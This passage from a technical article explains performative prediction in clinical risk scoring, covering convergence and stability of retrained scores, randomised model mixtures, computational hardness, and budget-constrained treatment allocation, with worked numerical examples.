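A slope gentler than −1 at the fixed point guarantees convergence only for scores that start nearby. Suppose that a score of 10% leads to a risk of 50%, and a score of 50% to a risk of 10%. Between scores of 20% and 40%, however, doctors respond less to differences in the score, so each extra point lowers the risk by only half a point. The fixed point is 30%. A score that starts at 40% goes to 25%, 32.5%, 28.75% and on towards 30%, but one that starts at 50% alternates between 50% and 10% indefinitely. Analysts have to start at the native risk, which may be far from the fixed point.

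A treatment does not have to be very effective to produce a steep slope if doctors switch from no treatment to full treatment over a narrow range of scores. In the linear case, by contrast, b = 1 requires help that removes all of a patient's risk, which few treatments can do. The drug in the hospital example raises the risk by only 10 points, but the scores alternate because every doctor acts at 25%. If the proportion of patients taken off the drug instead rose evenly from none at a score of 15% to all at 35%, the slope in that range would be −0.5, and the scores would run 30%, 22.5%, 26.25% and so on towards 25%. A strict cut-off can leave no fixed point at all, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also finds for schools that help students below a cut-off.

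When a model uses the same parameters for many patients, a change in one group's outcomes can alter another group's score, so the slope of a single curve no longer describes the process. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a corresponding condition for this case, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises what happens when that condition is not met.

### A steep response

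Liley and colleagues also give an example of alternation with a smooth curve:

h(z) = 1/(1 + (1 + z)⁸)

Without help, the risk is h(0) = 0.5, which means odds of 1 to 1. The response to a score z divides those odds by (1 + z)⁸. A score of 50% divides them by about 26, while a score of 4% divides them by less than 1.4. The formula is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, applied to −8 log(1 + z). (Liley and colleagues write "logit" for this function, although statisticians normally use that name for its inverse.)

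Starting from the native risk, the scores for this map and the two linear ones are as follows.

| Update map | ρ₀ | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | ρ₄ | ρ₅ | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − 0.5z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.394 | Converges to 0.4 |
| 0.6 − z | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Alternates between 0.6 and 0 |
| 1/(1 + (1 + z)⁸) | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.427 | 0.055 | 0.394 | 0.065 | Alternates between about 0.09 and 0.33 |

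Each score after the first equals the event rate in the year when doctors were using the previous score. In the steep case, doctors who see a score of 50% intervene so strongly that fewer than 4% of patients have the event. The following year the score is under 4%, the doctors do almost nothing, and about 43% of patients have the event. The swings then narrow, but they do not disappear. In the long run, the score alternates between 33% and 9% from year to year, and patients' actual risk is 9% when the score is 33% and 33% when the score is 9%.

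The average risk over this cycle is about 21%. At the fixed point it would be slightly lower, about 19.4%. Under the first score it would have stayed below 4%, but with much more treatment.

The slope at the fixed point is about −1.05, so this case is only just unstable. If the exponent were 7 instead of 8, the slope would be about −0.96 and the scores would converge from any start. At an exponent of about 7.45, the slope is exactly −1 and the scores still converge, but very slowly. A small increase in the doctors' responsiveness can therefore turn a score that settles into one that moves between 9% and 33%. The early swings look much the same in both cases, so the analysts would have little warning.

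The example assumes an unusually strong treatment, since few treatments reduce the odds of an event 26-fold. It also assumes that doctors forget past outcomes. A doctor who saw 43% of these patients deteriorate two years ago would probably not ignore the next group because their score had fallen to 5.5%. If doctors rely partly on memory, they respond less to the score and the swings are smaller. But the intervention function then depends on past years, which the model does not allow.

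### Sampling error, pooled data and smaller steps

Real scores also contain sampling error, which the recursion leaves out. In the linear case, suppose each refit adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. If b is below 1, the score's standard deviation around the fixed point approaches σ/√(1 − b²), which is about 1.15σ when b is 0.5 and 2.3σ when b is 0.9. A strong response amplifies the error because doctors act on it and their actions affect the next year's records. A score that would converge without sampling error may therefore keep fluctuating visibly.

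Critics of the cobweb model objected in the 1930s that farmers consider several years' prices, not just the latest. Analysts can similarly fit a score to several years of records. Liley and colleagues leave the long-term effect of this pooling open, but it is easy to work out in the linear case if nothing drifts. Suppose b = 1, where naive updating alternates between 0.6 and 0, and the analysts weight the last two years equally. The scores become 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.375, 0.338, 0.244 and so on, and their swings around 0.3 shrink over time.

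The methods that Fybish and Susnjak review include two that help retraining converge. One combines the results of several earlier training steps, and the other penalises large changes from the previous model. In the linear case with b = 1, moving the score only halfway to its newly fitted value would take it from 0.6 to the fixed point in one step.

These methods spare patients the swings, but they do not recover the native risk, because a score that has stopped moving under any of them must still satisfy z = h(z). When native risk really is drifting, pooled data and small steps also delay the correction that the analysts were refitting the model to make.

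### What the fixed point means

At the fixed point, the score is the risk of a patient whose doctors have seen that score and acted on it. Liley and colleagues describe such scores as predicting their own effect. In the linear case with b = 0.5, doctors respond to a score of 40% and 40% of patients have the event, so an evaluator would find the score perfectly calibrated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because using it produces data that never contradict it.

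Some users want exactly this number. A manager planning beds needs to know how many patients will be admitted under the care they will actually receive, and can find out by adding up the scores. A patient who asks what is likely to happen to them at this hospital, given how it usually responds to scores like theirs, also gets an accurate answer.

The score of 40% is misleading for a doctor deciding whether to intervene. It looks like the patient's risk without treatment, but that risk is actually 60%. The score is lower because doctors treat these patients. If the hospital adopts a guideline to treat only patients who score 50% or more, these patients will no longer be treated and their risk will rise to 60%. The same will happen if managers withdraw the score as unnecessary because the group's risk looks only moderate. In either case, 20 more of every hundred such patients will have the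 event.

Two patients with the same score may also need very different care. One might have a native risk of 60% that help lowers to 40%, while another has a native risk of 40% that no treatment can change. Both end up with a score of 40%. Liley and colleagues argue that neither convergence nor alternation is desirable, partly because a settled score can direct help to the wrong people.

A settled score also depends on how people respond to it. If another hospital adopts the 40% score for patients with the same native risk, but its doctors respond less strongly, with b = 0.2, then 52% of its patients will have the event. This happens even if the second hospital's records are sound, because the 40% score includes the effect of treatment at the first hospital.

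Convergence also limits what analysts can learn about how doctors respond. While the scores are still changing, similar patients receive different scores in different years, so the records show several points on the curve h. In the linear case, the year without a score shows that h(0) = 0.6, and the next year shows that h(0.6) = 0.3. If nothing has drifted and the analysts know that the response is linear, these two points give b = 0.5. Once the score has settled, every new year adds only the same point, h(0.4) = 0.4. Analysts could still recover the native risk from the early records, but not from the recent ones alone.

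### When the same people return

So far, each year has brought new patients with the original mix of covariates. In a variant by Liley and colleagues, the same patients return and the interventions have lasting effects. People can then move from one covariate profile (a set of recorded values) to another, so the recursion describes a profile rather than a person.

Suppose that each patient's risk equals a recorded severity x between 0 and 1, and that a score of ρ prompts help that permanently lowers x by 0.5ρ. Patients with x = 0.6 then have the update map 0.6 − 0.5z, as in the linear example, and the score for that profile runs 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and so on. But a patient who starts at 0.6 doesn't receive that sequence of scores, because the help changes their severity. In the first year their score is 0.6, and the help lowers their severity to 0.3. In the second year the refitted model scores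 a severity of 0.3 at only 0.15, and their severity falls to 0.225. Over the next two years it falls to about 0.14 and then 0.10.

This patient's risk never goes back up, because a low score means only that the patient gets no further help. Naive updating still does some harm. If the hospital had kept the first score, which gives each severity its native risk, the patient's severity would have halved every year and reached 0.04 by the end of the fourth year instead of 0.10.

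The analysts may also run out of data on patients with higher severity. After the first year, nobody in this group has a severity above 0.5, so there are no records of what happens to patients at 0.6. To score that profile again, the analysts must use data from newcomers or extrapolate.

Lasting changes to latent covariates alter the update map. Suppose the doctors in the hospital example leave patients on the drug but permanently correct high blood pressure in those with a score of 25% or more. The group's risk falls from 30% to 20%, and so does the score. The next year the doctors do nothing further, but the patients' blood pressure stays normal and their risk stays at 20%. The naive update now gives the correct native risk for these patients, because the intervention has permanently changed it. A new patient on the same drug, whose blood pressure has not been treated, still has a native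 risk of 30%. The two kinds of patient have identical entries in the January records, so the new patient also gets a score of 20% and no treatment.

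## When retraining settles in general

The update map describes one kind of patient at a time, so it does not cover models in which different kinds of patients share parameters, such as a logistic regression with one coefficient for age. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) also cover these models by applying the distribution map D to the model's full list of d parameters, θ.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a single record z, which contains a person's covariates and outcome. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Retraining replaces the model in use with the one that has the lowest average loss on the current data:

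θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)] for z drawn from D(θ)

The data stay fixed while the analysts compare candidate models, even though each model would produce different data if the hospital used it. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns it unchanged (G(θ) = θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces, and the model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

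### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if Lβ/γ is below 1. The table defines L, β and γ. Its last column gives their values for the linear example in the previous section, where the model is a single score θ, the event rate is 0.6 − bθ and the loss is squared error.

| Quantity | Definition | Linear example |
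|---|---|---|
| L, the sensitivity of the distribution map | Moving the parameters a distance r shifts the distribution of the data by at most Lr | b |
| β, the smoothness of the loss | Changing a record by r changes the gradient of its loss (the slope with respect to the parameters) by at most βr | 2 |
| γ, the strong convexity of the loss | In every direction, the loss curves upwards at least as much as the parabola γr²/2 | 2 |

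The theorem measures shifts in the data by Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to individual records that turns one distribution into the other. If the event rate falls from 40% to 30%, one outcome in ten has to change, so the distance is 0.1.

In the linear example the ratio is 2b/2 = b, which agrees with the earlier finding that the scores converge when b is below 1. The theorem also covers self-fulfilling predictions, because L limits the size of the reaction, whatever its direction.

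The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. If two models θ and θ′ are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most Lr, so the average gradient of any candidate model differs between the two data sets by at most βLr. G(θ) is the best fit to the data from θ, so its average gradient on those data is zero, and its average gradient on the data from θ′ is at most βLr. Strong convexity makes the gradient at least γ times the distance from the best fit, so G(θ) lies within (Lβ/γ)r of G(θ′). If Lβ/γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance between any two models. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so repeated retraining brings every other model toward it, and there cannot be two stable models.

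### What fails without each condition

The linear example with b = 1 showed that retraining can alternate forever when the ratio is exactly 1. Without strong convexity, it can alternate forever even if people hardly react to the model. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, its loss is zθ, and using it produces z = 0.01θ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is −1 if z is positive and 1 if z is negative. Unless θ starts at exactly 0, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever.

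Smoothness fails when a tiny change in a record can change its loss abruptly. Suppose analysts predict whether patients' systolic blood pressure will reach 140. One group of patients has a pressure of 140.5 under a score of 0 and 139.5 under a score of 1. A score of 1 brings them below 140, so retraining changes the score to 0, and their pressure rises above 140 again. A shift a hundred times smaller would have the same effect if it crossed 140.

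Squared error and log loss, the two most common losses, are not strongly convex for every individual record. Analysts can make them so by adding a penalty on large parameters (regularisation), and a heavier penalty raises γ and lowers the ratio. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful stable models. An extreme penalty holds every parameter near zero whatever the data are, so the model is stable but useless.

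The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel therefore let the data depend on the model's predictions instead of on its parameters. This is also more realistic, since doctors react only to the predictions, and two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions.

The theorem also assumes that analysts see the whole distribution D(θ), but real analysts see only a sample. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) calculate how much more data analysts need when people react to the model. They study prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the sets to be this reliable once the model is stable, the number of records must grow in proportion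 to 1/(1 − L)². Their L measures shifts in the data by the largest change in the probability of any event. When L is 0.5, analysts need four times as much data as they would if people did not react, and when L is 0.9, they need a hundred times as much.

If L is 1 or more, no amount of data guarantees reliable sets for every population, unless the sets list all possible outcomes. The proof compares two populations. In one, the event rate is slightly above the score, say by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 99%. In the other, it is one point below the score, down to a minimum of 1%. The only stable score is 99% in the first population and 1% in the second, yet at any score their event rates differ by at most two points. For any number of records, the gap can be made small enough that the analysts can't tell which population they are dealing with.

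### Stable and optimal models

In the linear example with b = 0.5, the stable score is 40% and has an average squared error of 0.24. The optimal score is 42.5%, which leads to an event rate of 38.75% and an error of about 0.239. It slightly overestimates the risk, but outcomes become slightly easier to predict because they vary less when the event rate is further from 50%. If the hospital used the optimal score, retraining would replace it with 38.75%. Patients did better under the original score of 60%, which led to an event rate of 30%.

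Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal model can be at most 2ML/γ apart, where M is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a record. Call the distance between them r. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γr²/2 higher than the stable model's. Switching to the optimal model's own data can lower its loss by at most MLr. With each model evaluated on its own data, the optimal model's loss cannot be higher than the stable model's, so γr²/2 cannot exceed MLr, and r cannot exceed 2ML/γ. In the linear example, M is 1 and the bound is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.025. The bound is informative mainly when people react very little.

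When people react strongly, a stable model can be the worst one available. Suppose a bank run has a 50% chance of happening if the published forecast is 50%, and raising or lowering the forecast by one percentage point raises or lowers that chance by two, within the limits of 0% and 100%. A forecast of 50% is stable, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also stable, and they are always right. The ratio here is 2, so the theorem does not rule out several stable forecasts.

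Despite this weakness, most research has concentrated on stability, partly because it is much easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that analysts can test for stability by deploying a model, refitting it on the resulting data and seeing whether it stays the same. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other possible model, judging each on the data it would produce if deployed. In game theory, a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. An optimal model corresponds to the choice of a leader who moves first and anticipates the response.

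Neither definition includes native risk. As Boeken and colleagues note, the framework leaves out the case in which no model is in use, so it cannot represent the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. They also show that the native-risk score can be a fixed point if analysts correct for the score's influence at each refit. This score generally does not minimise the performative risk.

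### Why a treatment threshold breaks the theory

The theorem assumes that the data change gradually with the model, but many doctors act on a cut-off. Suppose a person has a 60% risk if untreated and a 20% risk if treated, and doctors treat anyone with a score of 40% or more. Scores of 39.9% and 40.1% are 0.2 points apart, but they lead to event rates 40 points apart. The ratio of the second gap to the first grows without limit as the two scores approach the cut-off, so no finite L describes the reaction.

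This person has no stable score, for the same reason that no public forecast came true in the earlier threshold example. Retraining alternates between 60% and 20%. The person still has an optimal score, 40%. Of the scores that lead to treatment, it is the closest to the resulting 20% risk, and its average squared error of 0.20 is lower than that of any score that leaves the person untreated.

A varied population can smooth out the jump. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that lends to applicants whose credit score reaches a cut-off. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. If the bank moves the cut-off slightly, its decision changes only for the few applicants whose scores lie between the old and new cut-offs. The sensitivity L is therefore at most λB, where B is the highest density of applicants' scores. If a loan changes the risk by 40 percentage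 points and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then B is 1 and L is at most 0.4. If the scores are instead spread evenly over a band 0.2 wide, B is 5 and the limit rises to 2. This smoothing works because one parameter decides the treatment of many different people. If a model gives each kind of patient a separate score, the full jump remains for each kind.

### Randomising between models

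In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo get round the lack of a stable model by choosing at random between several models. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin to give each patient like the one above a score of 39% or 41%. The half scored 39% go untreated and have a 60% risk, and the half scored 41% are treated and have a 20% risk, so 40% have the event overall. The single score that best fits the pooled records is 40%, with an average squared error of 0.24. The coin-toss scores have an average squared error of 0.2441.

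A mixture of models is ε-stable if no single model would have beaten its average loss on the pooled data by more than ε. The coin toss is therefore 0.0041-stable. Moving the two scores closer to 40% can make this gap arbitrarily small but never zero, because one score has to stay below the cut-off. Farina and Perdomo prove the same for a similar example in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*.

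The coin toss leaves half of the patients untreated for no medical reason, as Perdomo's randomised forecasts do to some patients. The average risk is 40%, compared with 20% under a constant score of 40%. Stability means only that refitting to the pooled data would not improve the fit. Like the test that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose, the coin toss does show how the score affects patients. Once a hospital has learnt this, it has a good reason to stop tossing the coin.

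### Stability from no-regret learning

Many ordinary learning algorithms produce stable mixtures even though they were not designed to. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero, even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such an algorithm has deployed T models, picking one of them at random gives a mixture that is ε-stable in expectation, where ε is the average regret.

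People who react to a model are a special case of the opponent, so the regret guarantee covers them. The rest of the proof deals with sampling noise, which averages out to zero. The theorem requires bounded losses, fresh data in every round and a deterministic algorithm, but it places no condition on D, so D can have thresholds.

Retraining on the latest data alone is not a no-regret method. For the person with the 40% cut-off, it alternates between scores of 60% and 20%, with an average squared error of 0.36. A constant score of 40% would have averaged 0.24 on the same records, and the gap of 0.12 never shrinks.

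Retraining on all past data has vanishing regret if the loss is strongly convex. For the same person, the scores become 60%, 40%, 33%, 40%, 36%, 40%, 37% and so on. They approach 40%, but every second score is slightly below the cut-off, so the doctors keep treating one year and not the next. An analyst who looked only at the scores would think the loop had settled.

In Farina and Perdomo's own threshold example, retraining on all past data leads to a mixture that is both stable and optimal. The outcome is certain once the prediction is known, so predictions just above and just below the cut-off have the same loss. In the medical example, untreated patients are harder to predict than treated ones, and the mixture's error approaches 0.24 instead of the optimal 0.20.

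The result also holds for several institutions whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier theorem for this case required the square root of the sum of the institutions' squared ratios to be below 1, which becomes harder to satisfy with each added institution. The new result requires only that each institution use a no-regret algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo also cover data that depend on the whole history of models, for example when patients return each January already off a drug. The guarantee only compares the models with a single alternative on the data that actually appeared. If the hospital had used that alternative from the start, its patients might have had quite different histories.

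### How hard a stable model is to find

If D changes gradually, a stable model exists under mild conditions even when the ratio is above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them.

The difficulty begins just above the limit in the convergence theorem. Finding an ε-stable model is already hard at a ratio of about 1 + 68ε, or 1.068 if ε is 0.001. This is true even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. That case would only require solving a set of linear equations if the parameters were unbounded. When they have bounds, analysts also have to work out which parameters lie at the edge of their range, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with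 the number of parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for a narrow range of ratios just above 1, between the region where retraining converges and the region where the problem is hard.

There is also a proven lower bound that does not rely on any unproved assumption about computation. If analysts can learn about D only by deploying a model and refitting, the number of refits they need can grow exponentially with d whatever method they use, so the difficulty is not due to retraining alone.

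These results concern the worst case for models whose parameters interact. A single score with a continuous update map is easy to stabilise. If the resulting event rate differs from the score, a fixed point lies in the direction of the event rate, so each trial can halve the range that remains. Finding the best model can also be hard. It is NP-hard in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better result, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is hard even to find a classifier that no change to a single label would improve.

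### Reducing the number of deployments

Mixtures avoid the hardness result, but finding one with a no-regret algorithm may take very many deployments. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the gap under gradient descent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. Farina and Perdomo's second paper reduces the number to about d log(1/ε) for an accuracy of ε, up to smaller factors.

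The cutting-plane method tracks a region of possible parameters. In each round, the hospital deploys a model from the middle of the region, collects a fresh sample and computes the average gradient of the loss. The gradient points towards higher loss, so the method discards the part of the region on that side. When the region is small enough, the deployments stop, and the recorded gradients are used to calculate how often to use each deployed model. Only this mixture is sure to be nearly stable. In ordinary optimisation the final model would be the answer, but here every gradient comes from different data, so there may be no single stable model to find.

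The method needs a convex loss with bounded gradients, parameters within a known bounded range, and a distribution map that stays the same throughout, though the map may contain jumps. Each deployment requires a number of records proportional to 1/ε², or to 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo show that convexity is essential by constructing a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least a quarter.

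They also prove that when ε is below 1/d, no method can succeed with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. For a model with 20 parameters and an ε of 0.01, d log(1/ε) is about 90. A website that released a new model every week would finish in under two years. A hospital that refits once a year would need 90 years, and its patients and doctors would change during that time.

If the ratio is 1 or less, the hospital does not have to keep randomising. Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters in the mixture their method returns then gives a nearly stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, for which no earlier method worked with finite data. In the threshold example, where the condition fails, the average of 39% and 41% is 40%, but a person with that score always receives treatment, so their risk is 20%, not 40%.

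### Recovering the part that does not depend on the model

The results on mixtures assume nothing about how people react. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead assumes a simple form for the reaction and obtains much more from it. Suppose that while a score ρ is in use, the expected outcome for a person with covariates x is

s(x) + cρ(x)

where s is the "stable signal", the part that does not depend on the model, and c is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example, a website predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The signal is the quality of the video, and c is positive because the website displays videos with high predictions more prominently. In the linear medical example, s is the native risk of 60% and c is −b. The mix of people may change in any way from one model to the next, as long as no kind of person disappears altogether.

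The analysts minimise squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. The next score is then

ρₜ₊₁ = (s + cρₜ)/(1 + δ)

A map like this, a constant plus a multiple of the current score, is called affine. Scores that start away from the fixed point converge if and only if the absolute value of c is less than 1 + δ. Analysts normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it limits the feedback, and a large enough δ makes the scores converge however strong the feedback is.

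With the penalty, the settled score no longer matches the event rate. With s = 60% and c = −1, unpenalised scores alternate between 60% and 0. With δ = 1, they go 30%, 15%, 22.5% and approach 20%, but 40% of patients with a score of 20% have the event. If c is the same for everyone, the settled scores are proportional to native risk, so they still rank patients correctly.

If c varies, the scores can also rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose one patient has a native risk of 60% and c = −1, while another has a native risk of 40% that no treatment can change, so c = 0. Without a penalty, their stable scores are 30% and 40%, which reverses the order of their native risks. With δ = 3, the scores are 12% and 10%. The penalty corrects the order by making the scores so low that doctors hardly respond to them, which leaves the first patient's actual risk at 48% instead of the 30% it would be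 without the penalty.

Hardt also shows how to calculate s and c from three successive models. Without a penalty, each change in the score is c times the previous change, so

c = (ρₜ₊₂ − ρₜ₊₁)/(ρₜ₊₁ − ρₜ) and s = ρₜ₊₁ − cρₜ

In the linear example with b = 0.5, the first three scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45. The changes are −0.3 and 0.15, so c is 0.15/(−0.3) = −0.5, and s is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, the native risk. The stable score, s/(1 − c), is 0.4, so the analysts could move to it at once. The next three scores, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, give the same answers. A hospital that had lost its records from before the first score could still calculate the native risk, provided the scores were still changing by more than the sampling error.

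The calculation depends on the response being linear down to a score of zero. For the person whose doctors treat at 40%, the scores 60%, 20% and 60% give c = −1 and s = 80%, although the native risk is 60%. The error is smaller for the steep curve from the previous section, where the first three scores give a signal of about 46% and the native risk is 50%.

Drift distorts these estimates just as much. Suppose that in the linear example the native risk falls from 60% to 50% before the third model's data arrive. The third score is then 35% instead of 45%, and the calculation gives c = −0.17 and a native risk of s = 40%, although the true native risk was never below 50%. The same three scores would result if the native risk stayed at 60% but doctors began to respond more strongly, with c = −0.83. Analysts cannot tell from the three models alone which of these happened. Hardt confirms that the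 ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the feedback once the signal or the response varies over time, unless analysts know something about how they vary. Drift affects convergence less. If the feedback always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the first model's influence fades, though the scores may keep following a changing target.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. In a simple version, people write a fifth of the training text in each round, the current model generates the rest, and the next model reproduces this mixture perfectly. The human text acts as the stable signal, and c is 0.8. Any distortion in the first model shrinks by a fifth each round, leaving about a tenth of it after ten rounds. Without human text, c is 1 and distortions no longer shrink. Sampling errors then build up from round to round, and a rare expression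 missing from one round's sample never returns. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found this kind of degeneration, known as "model collapse". In other experiments, researchers found that adding new human text or keeping the old can prevent it.

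## Whom to treat when resources are limited

Refitting improves a score's fit to the latest data. The hospital that uses the score wants fewer emergency admissions, and it cannot afford to treat every patient intensively. Liley and colleagues express this aim as a constrained problem. In the symbols of their model, the hospital should minimise the expected event rate

E[f(Xˢ, gᵃ(ρ, Xᵃ), gˡ(ρ, Xˡ))]

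while keeping the average cost of intervention within a budget:

E[cᵃ + cˡ] ≤ C

Here cᵃ is the amount of resources needed to change a patient's actionable covariates in response to the score, cˡ is the amount needed to change their latent covariates, and C is the most the hospital can use per patient on average. Suppose that stopping a drug takes one appointment and treating high blood pressure takes three. With C = 0.5, a hospital with 1,000 patients has 500 appointments, enough to take 500 patients off the drug or treat high blood pressure in 166. The problem doesn't require the score to be accurate, so accuracy matters only if it leads doctors to use those appointments well.

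Many real limits are stricter than a limit on average cost. If each of 1,000 patients has a 10% chance of qualifying for a treatment each year, the average demand is 100 treatments a year, but demand will exceed 100 in almost half of all years. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) studies sequences of interventions, such as the treatments a patient receives during a hospital stay. Strategies with the same average cost can exceed a budget at very different rates, so Kim and Jang choose the strategy with the best outcome among those that keep the probability of an overrun below a set level. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a hospital that has exactly 100 treatments and accepts a 5% chance of running out would have to plan for an average demand of about 85.

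### Choosing the score, the response or both

If doctors' habits are fixed, the hospital can choose only the score, and the best score is the one that leads doctors to make the best use of the budget. If the score is fixed instead, the hospital can write guidelines on how doctors should respond to it, but in the model these guidelines can depend on a patient's age only through the score.

Liley and colleagues prove that the score is redundant if the hospital can freely choose both the score and the response to it. The lowest event rate it can reach this way is the same as with a rule that assigns interventions directly from patients' covariates. It can't be lower, because a score followed by a response already amounts to such a rule. To show that it needn't be higher, they use the score to encode the covariates rather than to estimate risk. For example, if a patient's age is 82 and their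 drug dose is 35, interleaving the digits gives a score of 0.8325. A doctor who knows the code can recover both numbers and then apply any rule.

A hospital that controls treatment therefore faces an ordinary allocation problem. It may still need predictions, but they should be about how each treatment would affect each patient. The theorem assumes that f and the costs are known, so it doesn't help the hospital estimate them.

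### Benefit per unit of cost

Suppose a hospital treats patients with treatment effect τ₁ and cost k₁, but not patients with effect τ₂ and cost k₂. Moving a small sum s from the first group to the second gives up sτ₁/k₁ prevented events and gains sτ₂/k₂, so it prevents more events overall whenever τ₂/k₂ is larger than τ₁/k₁. No such move can improve on treating patients in descending order of τ/k until the money runs out or nobody else would benefit.

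If every treatment costs the same, the rule is to treat the people with the largest expected effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) states this rule as a threshold. If there are enough resources to treat 20% of the population, everyone whose expected effect is in the top fifth receives treatment.

Ranking patients by benefit per appointment can fail when the budget covers only a few treatments and none can be given in part. With ten appointments, a hospital might treat one patient who needs six and gains 36 percentage points, leaving four appointments unused. Treating two patients who need five each and gain 25 points each would be better, although their benefit per appointment is lower. Among thousands of patients, the leftover is negligible. If doctors can vary the intensity of treatment, each additional unit of effort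 should likewise go wherever it prevents the most events. Uncertain costs are a more lasting problem. Kim and Jang cite a result by Sun (2026) that when the cost of a policy has to be estimated from data, no statistical rule can guarantee both staying within the budget and coming close to the best outcome.

The following invented example has three groups of 100 people and 100 equally expensive treatments. If nobody receives treatment, 150 people have the event.

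| Group | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Events prevented by treating the whole group | Total events if this group gets every treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 | 148 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 | 140 |

A hospital that treats the people at highest risk chooses group A and has 148 events, while one that treats those who benefit most chooses group B and has 120. Assigning treatments by lottery would lead to about 136 events, still fewer than targeting by risk. A more accurate prediction model would not improve targeting by risk, because the risks in the table are already exact. Costs can change which group should come first. If treating someone in group B cost four times as much as treating someone in group C, the hospital should start with group C, because the money needed to treat one person there would lower risk by 10 points, compared with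 7.5 points if spent on group B.

Ranking patients by risk or by benefit gives the same order when treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. In *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026) use the example of a treatment that halves every patient's risk, which would prevent 40 events in group A, 25 in group B and 10 in group C. In the extreme case, a treatment always works and its effect equals the person's risk. Liu and colleagues retell the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That person needs only a rain forecast because they already know what an umbrella does, but a doctor choosing a drug seldom knows as much about the drug.

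### Stable scores that waste the budget

A score at its fixed point predicts its own effect correctly, but it need not solve the constrained problem, as a counterexample from Liley and colleagues shows. In their example, two kinds of patient are equally common, with native risks of 26.9% and 73.1%. Doctors who see a score of ρ divide the patient's odds of an event by 1 + ρ, which uses log(1 + ρ) units of resources. A score of zero therefore leaves the odds unchanged and uses no resources, while a score of 100% halves the odds and uses 0.693 units. The first row of this table gives the scores that repeated refitting leads to, and the second gives a cruder pair.

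| | Score, lower-risk patients | Their actual risk | Score, higher-risk patients | Their actual risk | Average cost | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable scores | 23.0% | 23.0% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.347 | 0.428 |
| Alternative | 0% | 26.9% | 100% | 57.6% | 0.347 | 0.423 |

The alternative scores are badly wrong as predictions, but using them prevents about five more events per thousand patients for the same money. A small extra unit of effort lowers a patient's risk p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Under the stable scores, which are accurate, that unit lowers risk by about a third more for a higher-risk patient than for a lower-risk one, but the doctors still spend 30% of the budget on the lower-risk patients. Under the alternative scores, they spend the whole budget on the higher-risk patients, which is the best result any score can achieve with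 this budget and these doctors.

In other cases, a refitted score favours the wrong people. For example, two people, each typical of a larger group, might both have an 80% risk without treatment. Full treatment lowers the first person's risk to 20% and does nothing for the second. A native-risk score ranks them equally, while a refitted score ranks the second person higher, even though only the first benefits from treatment.

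Suppose doctors give each person a fraction of full treatment equal to their score. The first person's update map is 0.8 − 0.6z, so their score settles at 50%. The second person's score stays at 80%, because treatment never changes their outcome. The doctors therefore give more treatment to the person they cannot help. Together, the two people receive the equivalent of 1.3 full treatments, and the expected number of events is also 1.3. Giving one full treatment to the first person and none to the second would use less treatment and reduce the expected number of events to 1.0.

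### How a fixed capacity makes scores alternate

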